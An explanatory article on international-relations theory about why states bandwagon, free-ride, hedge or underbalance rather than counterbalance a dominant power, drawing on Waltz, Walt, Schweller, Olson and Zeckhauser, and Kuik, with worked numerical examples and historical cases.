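# Why states hedge, free-ride or underbalance instead of counterbalancing a dominant power

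## What balance-of-power theory predicts and what states do instead

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state grows much stronger than any other in its region or in the world, the others will arm or ally with one another to check this dominant power. Scholars have used the theory to explain the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. But many states have responded differently. Some joined the dominant power, some waited for others to deal with it, some stayed on good terms with everybody, and some were slow to respond because of quarrels at home. Much of the research since the 1980s is about these other responses and their causes.

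Balance-of-power theory starts from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above states. A citizen who fears a neighbour can call the police, but a state has only its own forces and whatever friends it can find. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued from this premise that states must survive before they can pursue anything else. A state with overwhelming strength could threaten the survival of the others, whatever it intends today, so the theory predicts that they will try to hold it back because of its power alone.

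States can balance against a dominant power in two ways. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own strength, mainly its armed forces and the economy behind them. In external balancing, it pools its strength with others in an alliance. An alliance can close a gap faster, but the ally may not fight. France went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would join in, but Austria-Hungary stayed neutral. *World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2008) uses the word "balancing" only for action that a state would not have taken if there were no dominant power, actual or prospective, to check. By this definition, a country that buys tanks because it fears a neighbor is not balancing against the United States.

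Waltz offered this as a theory of the international system, and Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, note a tension between that aim and how other scholars have used it. He could be right that balances of power form repeatedly even if his theory does little to predict what a particular state, such as Belgium, will do next year.

### Power or threat

The Cold War does not fit Waltz's version well. The United States was the richer superpower, but most other rich states allied with it. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) pointed out that the American alliance had considerably more capability than the Soviet one. If states balanced against power alone, some American allies should have moved to the Soviet side.

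Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threat, which depends on a state's power, its nearness, its offensive capability (how well its forces can attack others) and how other governments perceive its intentions. On this account, West Europeans had good reason to side with the stronger superpower, the United States, because the Soviet Union was close, had the land forces to seize territory in Europe, and looked hostile. Threat also helps explain why the coalitions that won the two world wars grew far larger than they needed to match Germany.

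Walt also had a practical purpose, because American officials had long feared that allies would join whichever side seemed to be winning. Dean Acheson warned the cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell to the Russians, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe would be at risk. If the officials were right, the United States would have had to defend places of little value in themselves, because each loss would have led to the next. Walt examined alliances in the Middle East and concluded that the officials were mostly wrong. He argued that threatened states usually resist, so an aggressor makes enemies as it advances, and that the burden of American security was therefore "relatively light".

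### Joining the stronger side

Waltz and Walt both treat bandwagoning as the opposite of balancing, and both thought it uncommon. For Waltz it means siding with the stronger state, and for Walt it means siding with the more threatening one. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) objected that Walt's method had produced the finding that bandwagoning is rare. Walt studied only states that faced a serious external threat, so he was bound to find that states form alliances out of fear.

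Waltz wrote that secondary states, when free to choose, "flock to the weaker side", where they are safer and more appreciated. Randall Schweller studied states that joined the stronger side for gain rather than out of fear. Napoleon assembled the Confederation of the Rhine in 1806 by enlarging Bavaria, Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt and Württemberg at the expense of the tiny German states around them, and all four joined willingly. Mussolini thought Hitler, who backed his ambitions in the Mediterranean, would appreciate him more than Britain and France, who did not. Italy declared war on France in 1940 to get a share of the spoils, and protecting itself from Germany had little to do with it.

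Schweller, then, argued that states balance and bandwagon for different reasons. They balance to keep what they have, which takes great sacrifice, and bandwagon to get something they want, which usually takes little. Dissatisfied states are the most likely to bandwagon. His examples are well chosen, but he did not count cases, so his claim that bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest is a judgement. He also conceded that Walt's theory held up fairly well for states under threat.

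Schweller argues that the coalition that finally beat Napoleon, which looks like a textbook case of balancing, would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states, several of which had been trying to get along with him. This case challenges the theory more than his others do, because the states balanced only after heavy provocation by France.

Bandwagoning is only one of the alternatives. The table sets out four.

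| Response | What the state does | What it hopes for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwagoning | Sides with the stronger or more threatening state | Safety, or a share of the gains | Italy joins Germany's war against France, 1940 |
| Free-riding | Enjoys security that others pay for | Protection at little cost | Allies of the United States in NATO during the Cold War |
| Hedging | Avoids a clear choice of side and takes measures that offset one another | Insurance against an uncertain future | Malaysia draws closer to China from the 1990s and keeps its defence ties with the United States |
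| Underbalancing | Does nothing, or too little, about a dangerous threat that it must help to stop | Often no single aim, because its leaders disagree or put other matters first | Britain and France facing Germany before March 1939 (disputed) |

Real cases do not always fit one category. Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler could be read as bandwagoning, meant to turn an attack elsewhere, or as buck-passing, the form of free-riding in which a state leaves a shared threat for others to confront, here Britain and France. Schweller thinks the two can hardly be told apart in such a case. Kuik (2008), in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers*, classes Malaysia's policy as hedging because Malaysia pursued profit from China while keeping a fallback, though its diplomacy alone could pass for mild bandwagoning.

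The other three terms describe what a state is trying to do, while underbalancing is an outsider's judgment that a state should have done more about a threat that was real and visible. That makes the 1930s a disputed example. The political scientist Robert Kaufman holds that Hitler gave ample notice of his aims and that the democracies dawdled. Walt replied that those aims were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously from March 1939. If Walt is right, the democracies were slow to learn more than they failed to balance. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2004) later traced underbalancing to fragmented states whose leaders have to worry about politics at home.

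### The coalition that did not form

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left one state far ahead of all the others and gave balance-of-power theory its clearest test yet. Waltz expected the other states to balance against the dominant one. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (Waltz 2000) called a world with a single great power the "least durable" arrangement for two reasons. Dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and even if they act with restraint, weaker states will worry about how they will behave later.

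Other states did very little to counterbalance the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth calculate that the American share of the major powers' defence spending rose from 47 percent in 1991 to 66 percent in 2006, years when, according to balance-of-power theory, a balance should have been forming. This spending took about 4 percent of American national income, against an average of nearly 10 percent in the 1950s and 1960s. In 2004 the United States spent more than six times as much on military research and development as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. The main change in the world's alliances was the expansion of NATO, the American-led alliance that Waltz had expected to dwindle and eventually disappear.

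France, Russia and China put up some resistance by working together to undercut American policy toward Iraq and Serbia, and China and Russia signed a friendship treaty in 2001. Some scholars call this "soft balancing", meaning the use of diplomacy, international institutions and law to constrain a dominant power without arming against it. Brooks and Wohlforth tested this explanation against others and concluded that the behaviour had other causes. Counting it as balancing makes the puzzle smaller but doesn't remove it, because no state built a military counterweight.

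Waltz did not think he had been refuted. He argued that enough great powers had survived earlier great wars for a new balance to form quickly, but that too few remained after 1991, so balancing would take longer. He acknowledged that his theory could predict that a balance would return but not when, which makes the prediction very hard to disprove. Layne, who had made the same prediction as Waltz in 1993, wrote in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He still thought the reasoning behind them was sound, and suggested that China's rise might be slowly fulfilling them. Because China has grown a great deal since then, the first fifteen years after 1991 are the best period for studying why states did not balance. The American lead was widest in those years, and the response to it was weakest.

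### Four reasons for doing little

States may have balanced little against the United States because it seemed harmless. This explanation follows most easily from Walt's theory, since power without threat should cause little alarm. In *American Primacy*, Walt (2002) was surprised by how modest the balancing had been, given how far ahead the United States was. He argued that governments in Europe and Asia worry more about their neighbours because the United States lies an ocean away and does not seek to dominate their regions. Waltz and Layne both distrust this explanation because good intentions can change while the power remains. Layne adds that some American allies built up their forces after 1991 without fearing attack, so that they could act on their own, which he calls "leash-slipping".

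Another possibility is that the leader was too strong. Brooks and Wohlforth observe that three centuries of evidence for balancing come from efforts to stop a state that was still rising. They argue that past a certain threshold, every further increase in a state's lead makes resistance less likely, because resistance becomes more burdensome and less effective. A challenger after 1991 would have had to catch up in wealth, technology and military reach all at once. Long before it caught up, it would have alarmed its neighbours, who might have moved closer to the United States.

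These two answers are easy to confuse because both involve distance from the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth separate them with a thought experiment in which Russia or China has the same potential power as the United States and American conduct is unchanged. They expect that either would then start to balance, even if it felt sure that the United States did not threaten its survival. In their view, a lack of fear was not enough to prevent balancing, and the burdens and risks of a challenge were much of the reason states held back. This is only a thought experiment, and someone who shares Walt's view could reasonably expect the opposite result.

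Each state may also have been waiting for the others to act. A coalition that restrains a dominant power benefits every state that fears it, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. During the Cold War, the United States solved this problem for NATO by bearing much of the cost itself. No state was ready to do the same for a coalition against the United States.

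Lastly, politics at home may have kept states from responding. Layne's list of things he and Waltz had missed includes the internal problems that held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan, practically all the possible challengers. Waltz made a similar point about the European Union, which had the people, money and technology of a great power but could act abroad only when all its members agreed. A ruler with domestic enemies may also choose foreign partners with those enemies in mind, and care much less about the world's balance of power.

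Not all of these responses are failures. A state that leaves a dominant power alone because it considers it harmless saves a lot of money, provided that judgement is correct. A state that declines a hopeless contest is being prudent, even if its citizens resent the result. Waiting is harder to assess, because governments may each act sensibly for themselves and still all end up less safe than they could have been. A state has plainly failed only when domestic quarrels block a response that the country needs and could afford.

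The reasons for not balancing also differ in what would end the inaction, which may help tell them apart. If states hold back because the leader seems harmless, a change in its conduct, such as an act of conquest, should set off balancing even without a shift in power. If they hold back because it is too strong, the same act would mostly frighten them into compliance, and balancing would have to wait for the gap to narrow. If they are waiting for one another, they would act once someone offered to bear most of the burden. If the obstacle is domestic, a new government might be enough.

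American strategists have drawn opposite advice from the absence of a coalition against the United States. Walt believed that American restraint was part of what kept other states from combining, and he urged Washington to use force sparingly, act with partners and keep reassuring other states. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that the threat of a counter-coalition hardly constrained the United States, which left it free to choose a restrained or an ambitious strategy. The argument continues between the camps that Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours restraint, calls "primacists" and "restrainers". If Walt is right, a United States that gave up restraint because nobody had balanced against it would remove one of the reasons nobody had.

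## Free-riding and the problem of forming a coalition

A coalition that holds back a dominant power also protects the states that stayed out of it. Its members cannot easily exclude those states from this protection, and they lose little or nothing when others share it. Economists call a benefit with at least one of these properties a collective good, or public good.

Governments tend to buy too little of a collective good when each decides alone, because each pays the full cost of what it adds but receives only part of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to NATO. They wanted to know why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its European allies, who were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves, and why NATO never fielded the number of divisions its members had declared necessary.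 They asked whether national interest alone would produce this pattern, which some people attributed to superior American morals.

Defence fits the definition imperfectly, since troops who guard one frontier cannot guard another at the same time. Deterrence fits it better, because a force that discourages an attack on one ally can often discourage an attack on its neighbour at little extra cost. Even on land the extra cost may be small. Once NATO was defending Germany and France, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing more.

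### How the model works

A country without allies buys defence until the last unit is worth just as much as the other goods it gives up. When the country joins an alliance, its allies' forces protect it for free, which is like a rise in income. People usually spread extra income over several things, so the country cuts its own defence budget somewhat and takes part of the gain as roads, schools or lower taxes. The more its allies spend on defence, the less it spends. The alliance reaches equilibrium when each member's budget is its best response to the others' budgets.

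Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which can buy defence at the same price. Suppose that Big Atlantis alone would buy 100 units and Little Atlantis 40. If both kept buying these amounts as allies, they would have 140 units, and neither would think the last units worth their price, so both would cut back. Big Atlantis would stop cutting when the total had fallen to 100. Little Atlantis, which wants only 40 units and already has 100 from its ally, would buy nothing.

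This extreme result ignores that a country that has already given up a great deal for defence becomes reluctant to give up more. To allow for that, Olson and Zeckhauser make Big Atlantis exactly twice the size of Little Atlantis, with the same income per head and the same tastes, and suppose that it supplies twice as much defence. Each citizen in either country then pays the same. But one more unit of defence, which costs the same in both countries, is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people there. So either Big Atlantis wants to supply more or Little Atlantis wants to supply less, and Big Atlantis ends up bearing a disproportionate share of the burden.

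The alliance also ends up with too little defence by its members' own standards. Each ally stops buying when the last unit's value to itself equals its cost, but the alliance as a whole would do best to continue until the last unit's combined value to all the allies equals its cost.

The tilt disappears if a country spends none of its windfall on other things, which may be nearly true in an all-out war. American mobilisation added greatly to Allied strength between 1941 and 1944, and Britain maintained or even increased its own effort. The shortfall remains even then, because each ally still counts only its own benefit.

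### A worked example

Four states value security at v = 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each chooses a contribution g and receives a payoff of v√G − g, where G is the total of all contributions. Because of the square root, each additional unit of security is worth less than the one before.

An extra unit of G raises √G by about 1/(2√G), so it is worth about v/(2√G) to a state, and it costs 1. The state wants to add more as long as v/(2√G) is greater than 1, which means as long as G is below v²/4. The largest state wants a total of 4, and the others want totals of 2.25, 1 and 0.25. Once the largest has contributed 4, the total already exceeds what any of the others wants, so they contribute nothing. This is the only outcome in which every state is content with its own contribution.

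The four states' values add up to 10, so their joint payoff is 10√G − G. By the same calculation, this is highest when G = 10²/4 = 25. Acting separately, they get less than a sixth of that amount.

| Value of security (v) | Would buy alone | Contributes when each decides separately | Payoff | Contributes if all pay in proportion to v | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
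| 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | | 4 | 16 | 25 | 25 |

The largest state pays the full cost, gets 40 percent of the benefit, and ends up worse off than the state that values security at 3.

Splitting the largest state into two states of value 2 each leaves the total value at 10 and the joint optimum at 25. But the state with the most at stake now has a value of 3. It contributes 2.25 and the others contribute nothing, so the total contribution falls from 4 to 2.25. The amount of security supplied depends on the largest single stake, so the same total interest produces less security when it is spread over more states. This is one reason to expect a coalition of middling powers to do badly even if together they have plenty to lose.

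Olson and Zeckhauser suggested the reverse, a union of NATO's smaller members, as a remedy. They thought the union would have more reason to contribute and would be in the American interest, and the idea still comes up in debates about European defence. The example shows why the smaller members might be less keen. If the states of value 3, 2 and 1 merge, the union has a value of 6 and contributes 9, which more than doubles total security. The old leader now contributes nothing and its payoff rises from 4 to 12, while the combined payoff of the three that merged falls from 12 to 9.

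Their other remedy was to have the allies share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share the benefit. In the example, the four states would pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of whatever total they chose. All four would then want a total of 25 and would be better off than before, as the right-hand columns of the table show. But the deal would be hard to keep. If the state of value 3 withheld its 7.5 units while the others paid, its payoff would rise from 7.5 to about 12.5.

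Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually have the better bargaining position, so a large ally may be unable to force them to pay. The large ally values its own contribution too highly to carry out a threat to withdraw it, and hard bargaining could win it only a small ally's small contribution. Expelling a small ally makes little sense if the common enemy would then absorb it. A country that lies behind an alliance member may not even need to join, since the alliance protects it anyway. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that American appeals to fairness were likely to be useless and divisive, because small allies were acting in their own interests.

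### What the NATO figures show

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen NATO members by their national product in 1964 and by the share they spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg came last in both, at 1.7 percent. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49. Chance alone would produce a correlation that high less than one time in twenty. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635. The pattern also held when they checked whether larger members spent more simply because they were often richer per head.

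The 1964 correlation depends heavily on two of the fourteen countries. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence share, 7.7 percent, in part because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Without the United States, it falls to about 0.36, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Leaving out both gives 0.65. The pattern therefore holds among the allies other than the United States only if Portugal is treated as a special case, and its colonial war is a fair reason to do so.

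Olson and Zeckhauser also tested their model on NATO's shared supply depots, pipelines and similar facilities. Members paid for these according to percentages they had negotiated, so each paid part of the cost of every addition. Under the model, large members then have no reason to pay more than their share. The larger a member's income, the smaller the proportion of it that went to these facilities (a correlation of −0.538). Relative to national income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States. This is good evidence that the way allies divide a bill affects who pays. But, as Olson and Zeckhauser partly acknowledge, smaller members had selfish reasons to pay under any rule, because the facilities were on the European continent, became the property of the host countries and earned them foreign exchange.

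The model did reasonably well outside NATO. Among 97 members of the United Nations, the larger ones came closer to paying their assessed contributions in full (a correlation of 0.404). Richer donors gave a larger share of their income as foreign aid in 1960 (0.770), but the correlation for 1962 (0.439) was not statistically significant, and Olson and Zeckhauser left that question open.

The economists Irving Kravis and Michael Davenport had concluded in 1963 that there was little basis for the feeling that the United States was overpaying. Olson and Zeckhauser replied that the two were largely asking about ability to pay. They added that most of the organisations Kravis and Davenport examined had agreed cost shares, and that their own model does not predict that larger members pay disproportionately in such cases. Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, judging fairness by the progressivity of British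 taxes, found that the United States paid about the right amount, the larger European allies too much and the smaller ones too little. A burden can be out of proportion to benefits and still be fair by another standard, such as ability to pay.

These correlations all compare countries at one moment, but the model's central claim is about what a country does when its allies spend more. Free-riding is the difference between what a state would spend without its partners and what it spends with them. In the worked example, the state of value 3 would buy 2.25 units alone but buys none alongside its allies, so it free-rides by 2.25 units. The state of value 1 also buys none, but it would have bought only 0.25 units alone. A low defence budget may therefore mean that a government relies on others, or merely that it sees little danger. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to follow the same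 country over time as its allies' budgets changed for reasons specific to those allies.

### When allies also buy something for themselves

In its simplest form, the model predicts that the largest ally pays for everything. This was plainly false of NATO, where even Luxembourg had a defence budget. One explanation is that a country's forces also bring it benefits that its allies do not share. A government may want an army to hold a colony, to confront a neighbour that is formally an ally, or to have more say over alliance policy. Portugal's troops in Angola served a Portuguese purpose, though they may also have added to NATO's total strength. Economists later generalised the model to treat military spending as producing both collective and national benefits.

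Olson and Zeckhauser argued that when allies trust one another less, each buys more military forces because a larger share of them serves its own purposes. A quarrelsome alliance may therefore have larger forces than a harmonious one, even if it coordinates badly. They advised the United States not to hope for too much unity, which "might prove extremely expensive".

Because military spending also brings private benefits to the state that pays for it, there is less reason to think that alliances must provide far too little defence, and it is risky to infer free-riding from a state's budget. These benefits help much less when the aim is to check a distant dominant power. An army bought to deter a neighbour adds to a coalition against that power only if the government is willing and able to use it that way. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the forces a state needs against local threats are often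 unsuited to checking the United States, and that most governments forced to choose buy the forces that deal with local problems. During the Cold War, by contrast, the Soviet threat was close to West Germany, so a division that protected the country also helped the alliance check the Soviet Union.

### Passing the buck or rushing to an ally's side

Olson and Zeckhauser studied how the members of an existing alliance share its costs. Garfinkel (2002) modeled how alliances form, without assuming that their members will stay at peace with one another. In the model, individuals compete for a resource such as territory, allies pool their efforts to win it, and the winner takes all of it. Allies that defeat a dominant power may likewise become threats to one another. A state that lets others do the fighting saves money and lives, and may also emerge stronger than they do.

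States pass the buck because they are tempted to free-ride. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), quoted by Brooks and Wohlforth, John Mearsheimer writes of two centuries of European and world politics that "great powers seem clearly to prefer buck-passing to balancing". But states do not always pass the buck. Russia hurried into a war to save France in 1914, though Stalin stood aside in 1939.

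Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to what governments believed about attack and defence. Their theory applies to a world of several great powers of similar strength, where each may need the others. If leaders think that attackers win quickly, they expect an ally under attack to collapse unless help comes at once. They commit themselves in advance, so a reckless ally can drag them into war, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. If leaders think that defenders can hold out, waiting looks safe because they expect that the ally will probably survive and that even a victorious aggressor will be exhausted.

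Russian planning before 1914 suggests that states are less likely to pass the buck when they expect an ally to be defeated quickly. In 1910 Russian staff officers expected Germany to attack Russia first, yet they resisted a tighter commitment to France. They later concluded that Germany would almost certainly attack France first, which should have made it easier to wait. Instead they tightened the alliance, because by then they expected the fighting in the west to end quickly, perhaps with France out of the war and Germany free to turn east. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, and lost a force of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. The episode counts against the simpler idea that states balance when they expect to be attacked first and pass the buck when they don't.

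Geography matters for the same reason beliefs do. Britain had the Channel and a strong fleet, so a French defeat was less immediately dangerous to it than to Russia. It sent a small force in 1914 and left most of the early fighting to its allies. It took on much more of the fighting only in 1916, when French resources and morale were close to exhaustion and Russia looked likely to be forced out of the war.

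By the late 1930s most leaders had learned from trench warfare that attacks were slow and caused heavy losses. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time, and according to Khrushchev he was surprised when France fell in 1940. French and British leaders meanwhile tried to shift the burden onto each other. France could have extended the Maginot line, its belt of fortifications facing Germany, to the sea. French leaders preferred to leave the route through Belgium open, because closing it might have encouraged Britain to keep its army at home. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the British war minister, wanted to announce that Britain would send no army to the continent under any circumstances, so that France would stop counting on British troops and finish the line.

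As a result, France went to war at a very bad time. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, Hitler would have needed most of his army to overcome Czechoslovakia, and France would have had an advantage of seven to one in the west, where Germany's fortifications were about 5 percent complete. France did not fight because Britain offered no help. A year later, Germany could use 35 divisions in the west while it attacked Poland, compared with 8 in the 1938 plan, and the number of bunkers there had risen from 517 to 11,283. France then declared war because it expected a British army to come, but by May 1940 Britain had sent four divisions.

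It is less clear that beliefs about defence caused this behaviour. General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on the German line would be a "modernized Somme", but told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. His estimate changed with his audience, so he may have been looking for excuses. Christensen and Snyder accept that the wish to pass the buck partly drove the French estimates, but argue that a government concerned only with avoiding casualties would never have guaranteed Poland and would have hoped that Hitler went east. That shows some strategy in French policy, but not that beliefs about defence came before the wish to pass the buck. The theory is also built around two wars, so it has not been tested much.

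Today, the argument applies more to regional powers and their allies than to a lone superpower. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies it to the American alliances in Asia and expects the allies to have less room to hedge as China and the United States compete.

### When nobody wants to go first

European states eventually combined against Napoleon and Germany, despite this waiting. Brooks and Wohlforth claim that balancing becomes less likely once a leader is far enough ahead, an argument that goes back to Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), the prevailing view through the 1990s was Waltz's, that a world with one superpower would not last. Wohlforth argued that such a world was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was an American failure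 to stay involved abroad.

His case rests partly on the claim that an alliance is a poor substitute for a single state. Its members must agree on who leads, who pays and what strategy to follow, and they keep their own armies and aims. Past coalitions also faced powers in the middle of a continent, such as France or Germany, whose neighbours had obvious reasons to fear them, while the United States lies offshore.

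Brooks and Wohlforth add that the larger the leader's advantage, the more members a coalition needs and the more closely they have to work together. NATO managed this, but it had the United States to lead it and faced a Soviet Union that was competitive mainly in land forces. A coalition against the United States would have neither advantage. Several of its most likely members are American allies with a lot to lose, so Washington could offer favours to some and divide the rest. Many have also spent decades building armed forces and arms industries designed to work alongside American ones.

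A high threshold changes the problem in the worked example. Suppose the four states still have values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but contributions achieve nothing until they total 25. The largest state would gain 20 from reaching that total but would have to contribute 25 to reach it alone, so it does not start, and neither does anyone else. Yet if the four contributed in proportion to their values, all of them would be better off, and none would gain by free-riding, because the coalition would fail without its contribution. The states hold back because they doubt that the others will contribute. If the largest state put in its share of 10 units first and the others contributed nothing, it would lose all 10, and the dominant power might punish it as well.

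The two problems have different remedies. Overcoming ordinary free-riding requires someone to carry most of the burden or enforce each state's share. If states are instead afraid to go first, it may be enough for each to make a pledge that binds only if the others pledge too. Real coalitions probably face a mixture of the two problems, since a coalition's power rarely goes from useless to fully effective at an exact point.

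China in the 1990s is the best evidence that early movers are exposed. Brooks and Wohlforth draw here on Avery Goldstein, a specialist on Chinese strategy. China was still far weaker than the United States, but its growth and its assertiveness in maritime disputes had begun to worry its neighbours. The United States updated its alliances with Japan and Australia and increased military cooperation in Southeast Asia. Chinese leaders feared that this was the start of an effort to contain China, and from the middle of the decade they avoided directly challenging the United States. But one case cannot show where the threshold lies, and Chinese leaders may have had other reasons for restraint, such as their need for foreign trade.

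The argument also depends on the American lead staying large. Brooks and Wohlforth's figures for 2006 put Chinese military spending at $49.5 billion and American spending at $528.6 billion. Joshua Shifrinson, writing for the Cato Institute in 2023, objected that the United States no longer behaved like a state without rivals. Officials were arguing that it could not meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and were trying hard to enlist India, Japan and others against China. By then Brooks and Wohlforth no longer considered "unipolarity" an adequate description, and put China in a class by itself, below the United States and above the other powers. They still expected that, for a long time, only the United States would be capable of being a superpower. If the gap has narrowed enough for China to pay most of the cost of opposing the United States by itself,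 the difficulty of forming a coalition matters much less to China, though it still matters to the smaller states that would have to decide whether to join one.

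## Hedging as insurance under uncertainty

A small state may stay out of a coalition against a dominant power even if it does not expect other states to counter that power for it. It may not know which great power will endanger it in ten years, or whether the power that offers protection today will still offer it then. This uncertainty is a reason to hedge. The most influential account of hedging comes from Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia.

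The term "hedging" has long been used in farming and finance. A wheat farmer who sells half the harvest in spring at a fixed price gives up some profit if prices rise by autumn, but survives if they collapse. Kuik and Rozman argue in *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2015) that people hedge when the stakes of a transaction are high and its outcome is uncertain, and that weak states do the same among competing powers.

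A small calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a state can side with power A, side with power B, or hedge, and that one of the two powers will prove to be the better partner. Siding with the better partner is worth 10, siding with the other is worth −10, and hedging is worth 3 either way. If the state believes A is the better partner with probability p, siding with A is worth 20p − 10 on average, which beats hedging only when p is above 0.65. Siding with B beats hedging only when p is below 0.35, and in between the state does best to hedge. Higher stakes widen this range. If the wrong choice is worth −30, hedging is best for any p between 0.175 and 0.825. Punishment by the two powers narrows the range. With the original payoffs, if they punish hedging so heavily that it is worth less than zero, the state should pick a side however unsure it is.

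### The policies that make up a hedge

When Kuik compared Malaysia and Singapore in 2008, analysts were already arguing that neither was simply balancing against China or bandwagoning with it. Evelyn Goh, a scholar of Asian security, had written in 2005 of a "middle position" that let governments avoid choosing one power at the obvious expense of another. Kuik identified five policies that make up this position and placed them on a scale between complete rejection of a great power (full balancing) and complete acceptance of it (full bandwagoning). By 2015 he had added a sixth by treating economic diversification as a separate policy.

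Three of the six hedging policies are meant to get as much as possible from good relations with the rising power. "Economic pragmatism" means taking whatever trade and investment the power offers. "Binding engagement" means drawing it into regular meetings and institutions, which keeps communication open and may make it more content with the status quo. "Limited bandwagoning" means deferring to it on selected issues without accepting a subordinate place.

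With the other three, the state prepares for relations to go wrong. It spreads its trade and investment so that it does not depend on one partner ("economic diversification"). It uses diplomacy to keep several powers involved in the region, so that none dominates ("dominance denial"). And it improves its armed forces and builds defence partnerships without naming an enemy ("indirect balancing").

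Kuik holds that a state is hedging only if it pursues policies the great power likes, such as trade, while also taking precautions the power dislikes, such as arming. The precautions insure what the state gains from the relationship. Kuik and Rozman also distinguish hedging from non-alignment, since a state can decline to take sides without taking any offsetting measures. "Heavy" hedgers invest more in diplomatic and military precautions than "light" hedgers do.

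### When states hedge

In 2008, Kuik explained states' choice of hedging policies mainly by rulers' need to justify their authority at home. In *Explaining Hedging* (2024), he argued that external conditions determine when a state hedges and domestic politics determines how.

This model has four cases, which combine two outside conditions. The first is how certain a government is that it faces a principal threat, by which Kuik means an immediate danger that predominates in every important area. The second is how certain it is that it has a principal patron, a power that offers reliable and lasting support.

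| | Low certainty about a principal threat | High certainty about a principal threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High certainty about a principal patron** | Bandwagoning for profit | Balancing |
| **Low certainty about a principal patron** | Hedging | Bandwagoning for security |

A state that knows who threatens it and who will defend it has good reason to balance. If it knows who threatens it but has no dependable defender, it will probably submit to the threatening power. If it has a generous patron and no serious threat, it sides with the patron for the benefits. A state that is sure of neither hedges, because taking a side would bring risks it cannot estimate. Kuik considers this by far the most common situation. He gives Malaysia as an example of a change. It gave up its alliance with Britain for neutrality after Britain decided in 1968 to withdraw its forces from the region.

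The matrix adds a condition to Walt's claim that threatened states usually resist. When a dominant power becomes an unmistakable threat, its neighbours balance against it only if they can count on a protector, and otherwise should give in. The matrix also suggests that American promises alone might not produce a coalition, because a state that became sure of American support but saw no serious threat would move toward the United States for the benefits and might have little interest in confronting anyone.

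Hedging and free-riding are different, though a state can do both. Goh argued that Southeast Asian states relied on continued American dominance to restrain China, which the United States mostly pays for. A firmer American guarantee should lead a hedger to take a side and a free-rider to spend less on its own defence. NATO's smaller members had taken a side, so they were free-riding but not hedging.

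The left-hand column of the matrix, low certainty about a threat, treats two different situations as one. A government may be unable to tell whether a neighbour is dangerous, or it may be confident that none is. Kuik's description of hedging assumes the first situation, and his description of bandwagoning for profit assumes the second. A state that is confident of its safety and has no patron would therefore fall in the hedging cell, though it has little to insure against. Kuik also writes that a state stops hedging once it is certain of both its threat and its patron, but in the matrix certainty about either one is enough to move it out of the hedging cell.

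In *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia* (2020), published in the online journal the Asan Forum, Kuik expects sharper rivalry between the United States and China to produce more hedging, because it makes both powers harder to predict. Observers often argue the opposite, that rivalry leaves less room to hedge. Kuik expects that room to disappear if the two powers go to war, because the fighting would draw in smaller states whatever they preferred. The calculation above supports him only in part. More uncertainty does favour hedging, but rivals may also start to punish states that refuse to choose, and the result then depends on which effect is stronger.

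### Three goals and no single partner

Kuik's 2024 article reduces hedging to three approaches. Active neutrality means refusing to side with one power against another while trying to keep good relations with both. Inclusive diversification means building ties with as many powers as possible in trade, diplomacy and defence. Prudent fallback cultivation means preparing alternatives in case a partner turns hostile or leaves. Kuik's book *Theorizing Hedging* (2026) keeps the first two and lists "adaptive offsets" as the third.

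A state can be neutral in this sense without being equally close to both powers. It may train mostly with the American navy and borrow mostly from Chinese banks. Kuik calls this non-alignment through "multi-alignments", in which the state has several partners but no binding promise to fight for any of them. In his account, one tie offsets the risk of another. Defence cooperation with both powers, for example, insures the state against the United States losing interest and against China turning aggressive.

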